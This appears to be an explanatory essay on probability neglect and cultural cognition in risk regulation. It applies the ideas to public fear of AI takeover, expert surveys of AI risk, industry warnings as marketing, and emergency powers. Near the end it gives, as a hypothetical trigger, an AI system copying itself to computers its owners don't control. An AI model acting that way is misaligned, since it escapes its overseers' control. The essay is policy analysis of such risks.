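Elected officials have strong reasons to act on public fear even when the feared event is very unlikely. In the summer of 2001, American news media ran hundreds of stories about shark attacks, although no reliable evidence showed that attacks had increased, and Florida eventually brought in new rules. Sunstein expects such rules whenever a frightening outcome is easy to picture, because voters who neglect probability will demand them however unlikely the outcome is.

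Public pressure can also lead governments to pass laws that don't account for large differences in cost. In 2001, the new Bush administration suspended a cut in the US legal limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion, but an outcry forced it to let the change go ahead. Zeckhauser and Sunstein cite an estimate that the stricter limit would cost 86 cents a year per household in the largest water districts and $163 in some of the smallest. If each household gains about the same protection, those in the small districts pay about 190 times as much for it. Comparing costs with benefits would suggest a much stricter limit for large districts than for small ones.

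Sunstein's remedy is to put specialists between public fear and the law. They would review bills as scientists review each other's papers, and legislatures would leave more decisions to agencies. A central office would compare the costs and benefits of what the agencies propose. The United States already has such an office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which Sunstein ran from 2009 to 2012.

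Sunstein wants these checks to work against complacency as well. A yearly 1-in-1-million risk of death may not deserve one person's attention, but among 330 million people it means about 330 deaths a year. He thinks governments should act on such a risk even if the public treats it as zero.

He also doesn't think officials should ignore unfounded fear. Frightened people suffer, and they may stop flying or opening their post, which harms others. If information fails to calm them but a cheap measure would, he thinks the government should adopt that measure. Zeckhauser and Sunstein compare this with using mounted police, whose horses' hoofbeats reassure people at night even though patrol cars may catch more criminals. Such measures can also backfire, since a police officer at the door of every college building might remind students of shootings.

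Sunstein generally advises resisting public alarm, but he makes an exception for catastrophes. In 2002, he accepted that heavy spending against something like biological terrorism might be worthwhile even if an attack were very unlikely. In his book *Laws of Fear* (2005), he proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle: when a harm could be catastrophic and its probability is unknown, governments should take special precautions, while still considering their cost. AI takeover seems to fit that description, so his general advice may not apply to it.

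Cost-benefit analysis also depends on public psychology. To put a dollar value on preventing a death, officials use the extra pay in dangerous jobs or surveys that ask people how much they would pay to reduce a risk. People answering those surveys may neglect probability, the same error the analysis is supposed to correct.

### What death counts leave out

In his 1987 *Science* article, Slovic concluded that lay people sometimes lack information about hazards, but that their idea of risk is richer than experts' and includes legitimate concerns missing from most expert assessments. Suppose two factories each kill one person a year on average. The first kills workers who know the danger and earn extra for it, while the second kills children who live downwind. Few people would call it a mistake to object more to the second factory.

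Even counting deaths involves a choice of how to count them. In Slovic's example of American coal mining between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths fell sharply per ton of coal but rose slightly per miner. An analyst who reports only deaths per ton would call mining safer, and a miner could reasonably disagree.

Sunstein accepts part of this argument. He writes that democratic governments should respond to people's "reflective values, not to their blunders." On this view, caring more about the children is a value, while believing that the factory kills 1,000 of them a year is a blunder. Consent and fairness don't obviously explain why people would pay almost as much to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock as to avoid a 99% chance.

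They might explain some apparent neglect, however. Suppose a household would pay $200 to stop a company from burying nuclear waste nearby without its agreement, whatever the odds of harm. Its payment would hardly change if the risk rose from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000, so a researcher would record probability neglect. Zeckhauser and Sunstein mention this possibility in a footnote about the study of nuclear waste and radon. This explanation can't account for the Basel experiments with drug side effects, in which nobody had wronged the patient.

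### Are people arguing about danger or about how to live?

Kahan, Slovic, Donald Braman and John Gastil reviewed Sunstein's book in *Fear of Democracy* (2006) and argued that he had overlooked cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about danger that fit one's worldview. The idea builds on Douglas and Wildavsky's cultural theory of risk.

In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, Kahan describes three models of how people judge risk. A "rational weigher" compares costs and benefits, and any fear comes afterwards. An "irrational weigher", the model he attributes to Sunstein, relies on feelings instead of that comparison. A "cultural evaluator" considers what it would mean for her values if the law declared an activity dangerous. To someone who admires self-reliance, a strict gun law may look like an official judgment against people like him.

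Emotion helps the cultural evaluator see what is at stake. Kahan takes this idea from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who describes emotions as judgments of value. Grief at a friend's death, for example, is an accurate response to losing someone who mattered. A parent who felt no fear when her child was in danger would not fully grasp what was at stake.

The best evidence for cultural cognition is that many disputes about risk are among members of the public rather than between the public and experts. Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), in which Kahan looks back on the debate, reports that people who scored highest on tests of reflective reasoning were the most divided over climate change, fracking and carrying concealed handguns. If hasty, emotional thinking caused these disputes, those people should have agreed more than others did.

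In one experiment by Kahan and colleagues, people interpreted a small table of results from an invented study. People who were better with numbers got the right answer more often when the study was about a skin cream. When it was about gun control, skill with numbers helped mainly if the right answer suited their politics. Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results.

Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006) that cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality (the ordinary limits of human thinking), not an alternative to it. People pick up beliefs from those around them, and those beliefs can be wrong. In his view, officials act undemocratically if they ignore people's values, but not if they ignore their factual errors. Kahan and Slovic answered in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006) that a genuine commitment to democracy rules out dismissing popular views of risk in this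 way.

Kahan's evidence weakens Sunstein's account of where errors come from, since some people seem to reason their way into them. But it doesn't show that these people's conclusions aren't errors. The question about the gun-control table had a right answer, and people who got it wrong had misread the numbers. How often reactors fail is also a factual question, even though values can settle whether a town should accept one.

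Kahan and his co-authors also concede that the best defence of Sunstein's programme may be that technical cost-benefit analysis keeps the law out of a bitter fight over whose way of life the state endorses.

Americans' views of some risks, such as artificial sweeteners and mobile phone radiation, do not split along cultural lines. Their views of AI may be starting to split this way, as concern about extinction has risen among liberals but not conservatives since 2023. If the split grows, Kahan's findings suggest that better information alone may not bring the two sides together.

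### Judging a reaction when nobody agrees on the odds

A critic needs to know the probability of a flood to say that someone overreacts to the risk of one. For AI takeover, whether a reaction counts as an overreaction can depend almost entirely on whose probability estimate the critic uses.

Suppose a halt to AI development would cost each person $500 a year and halve the chance of a takeover that kills everyone. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use, and the chance of takeover is 1% a year, the halt is worth $50,000 a year to each person. If the chance is 1 in 1 million a year, the halt is worth $5. A voter who supports it would therefore be paying a hundredth of its value in the first case and 100 times its value in the second.

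Critics can still test for neglect without agreeing on the odds by checking whether people's responses vary with their own estimates. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 10% should be willing to give up much more to prevent it than someone who puts it at 0.1%. If both would give up the same amount, at least one of them is probably not using their own estimate.

Sunstein says it is reasonable to avoid the option with the worst possible outcome when probabilities are unknown. Many of the Basel students did this when they chose between drug side effects, but it was a poor rule for them because they knew the odds. With AI takeover, the same behaviour might be a sensible response to not knowing the odds.

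Zeckhauser and Sunstein note that strict Bayesians, who express every uncertainty as a probability, would reject this exception and still use their best guess. Another problem with looking only at the worst case is that it would justify the same precautions against a takeover whether its chance were 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 billion.

Precautions can have bad worst cases too. Sunstein points out that strict rules on genetically modified food might prevent ecological damage but also block crops that would improve health. A halt to AI could delay medical treatments or give the lead to a country that refused to stop.

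### Two surveys of experts and what each one asked

In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts estimated how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do between 2025 and 2030. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts usually answer, see a summary of the group's views and then revise their answers. For 18 of the risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10%, assuming governments and companies took no further measures specific to AI.

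A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, twice the level that defines a US flood zone. The chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85% if the 18 risks were independent, but it could be much lower because they overlap heavily. For example, a cyberattack might also involve dangerous capabilities and rivalry between companies.

The experts also used a very broad definition of catastrophe. It included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as the collapse of privacy. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005, so it would have qualified on cost alone. The experts thought that practical, cost-effective safeguards would help, but even with these in place they put five risks above 10%. One was environmental harm and another was inequality and unemployment, neither of which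 requires an AI takeover.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers the open-ended question "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk. The most common concern was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

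Another 4.0% of answers mentioned alignment and control (whether AI will follow human wishes), 2.0% mentioned advanced AI, and 1.0% mentioned human disempowerment. An answer could fall into more than one category, so at most about 10% raised any of the four concerns closest to takeover.

Karanam concludes that AI researchers are mostly not preoccupied with extinction, and their answers support that. But the answers don't show that researchers think extinction is impossible or even very unlikely. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance of happening this century may still worry more about the fake videos she saw last week. Some researchers dismissed the danger directly, including one who was worried about how people use much simpler AI rather than about rogue superintelligence.

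The MIT panel estimated the likelihood of many kinds of severe harm, while the UCL team asked each researcher for their greatest worry. The same person could honestly give one of those harms a 10% chance in the first survey and write "misinformation" in the second. The samples also differed, because MIT recruited people who work on AI risk, including staff at government safety institutes, and they may be more alarmed than AI researchers in general. Neither survey provides a probability of AI takeover that could settle whether the public is overreacting.

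### Is the extinction story a sales pitch?

Some critics object to how companies have shaped the discussion. The alarm of September 2026 began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that estimate "not unreasonable" on British television.

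In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed this story on the public. He thinks companies have encouraged a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and that journalists then treat these men as the natural authorities on the danger. He says the real argument against them is about this framing, not the numbers.

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, points to a financial motive for warning that AI could be catastrophic. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a technology that could end civilisation sounds powerful enough to justify a very high price. He accepts that the risks can be real even if the warnings also work as advertising.

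A warning is weaker evidence when the company giving it has a motive to exaggerate. If the company would warn of extinction whether or not it believed in the danger, the warning should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk. But the motive does not make the danger less likely. It also can't explain every warning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely.

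### Approval before anything has gone wrong

Before any crisis, governments might ask the public to approve a halt to AI or emergency powers to shut down data centres. The experiments on shocks and insurance didn't involve votes, so applying their results to such decisions is an inference.

Someone who thinks a danger is too small to worry about may support an emergency power because it seems harmless if nobody will use it, or oppose it because it seems pointless. Either way, she may not have considered who would hold the power, or for how long. The majority who support a pause in AI development could include many people who reasoned this way.

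Such support may disappear when people have to pay. In July 2012, the US Congress passed a law, with broad support, that raised premiums for many subsidised homes towards the fair price of flood insurance. When the higher bills came, owners protested. Maxine Waters, one of the two members of Congress who gave the law its name, called for a delay, and in March 2014 Congress reversed or limited many of the increases. Some of the increases were very large, so many people who changed their minds may have had good reason to.

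Deciding early gives people time to argue over the details. West Germany debated emergency laws for about ten years before parliament passed them in 1968, amid mass protests. The laws allow a committee from both houses to act if parliament cannot meet during an attack. Germany has never declared a state of defence, so nobody knows how well the arrangement would work.

### Approval after a scare

After a frightening event, people think about the danger but may ignore how likely another such event is. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, widening the government's surveillance powers. The Senate had passed it by 98 to 1. Congress set 16 of the act's provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but after a short extension it made 14 of them permanent. Expiry dates may therefore be weak protection against powers that lawmakers approve in a hurry.

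A scare can also stop a technology. Zeckhauser and Sunstein blame the accident at Three Mile Island for halting construction of new nuclear plants in the United States for 30 years, although the official inquiry estimated that it would cause less than one case of cancer. They are sure that the coal and oil plants built instead did more harm. The accident was probably not the only cause, because orders for reactors had been falling since the mid-1970s as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly.

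A precaution can easily seem excessive once the danger has passed. When letters containing anthrax killed a few Americans in late 2001, nobody knew how many more such letters were in the mail. Zeckhauser and Sunstein admit that the response to any one case may look excessive only because people were lucky, so they base their argument on the pattern across many cases.

Deciding late worked out better with compulsory flood insurance. The federal programme was voluntary when it began in 1968, and few people joined. After Tropical Storm Agnes caused severe flooding in 1972, Congress required flood insurance for federally backed mortgages in flood zones. The number of policies rose from roughly 100,000 to more than a million within about five years. After the Midwest floods of 1993 showed how many homes still had no cover, Congress added penalties for lenders who ignored the rule.

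Uptake in the flood zones is still only around 30%, but the rule has protected some owners long after memories of Agnes faded. A law passed after a scare can stay useful once the fear has passed, if its terms are sound.

Congress could learn from Agnes because the country could still pass laws afterward. People might not have that chance after an AI takeover. A smaller AI accident could prompt a decision in time, but one may never happen, or it may draw attention to the wrong danger.

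Lawmakers could settle the terms of an emergency power while people are calm and let it take effect only after a specified alarming event, such as an AI system copying itself to computers its owners don't control. To check how much thought lies behind public approval, pollsters could tell some people that the chance of an AI takeover is 1 in 10 and others that it is 1 in 10,000, describe the power's drawbacks to both groups, and compare support. If support were 60% in both groups, the majority would not show that people had weighed the risk.
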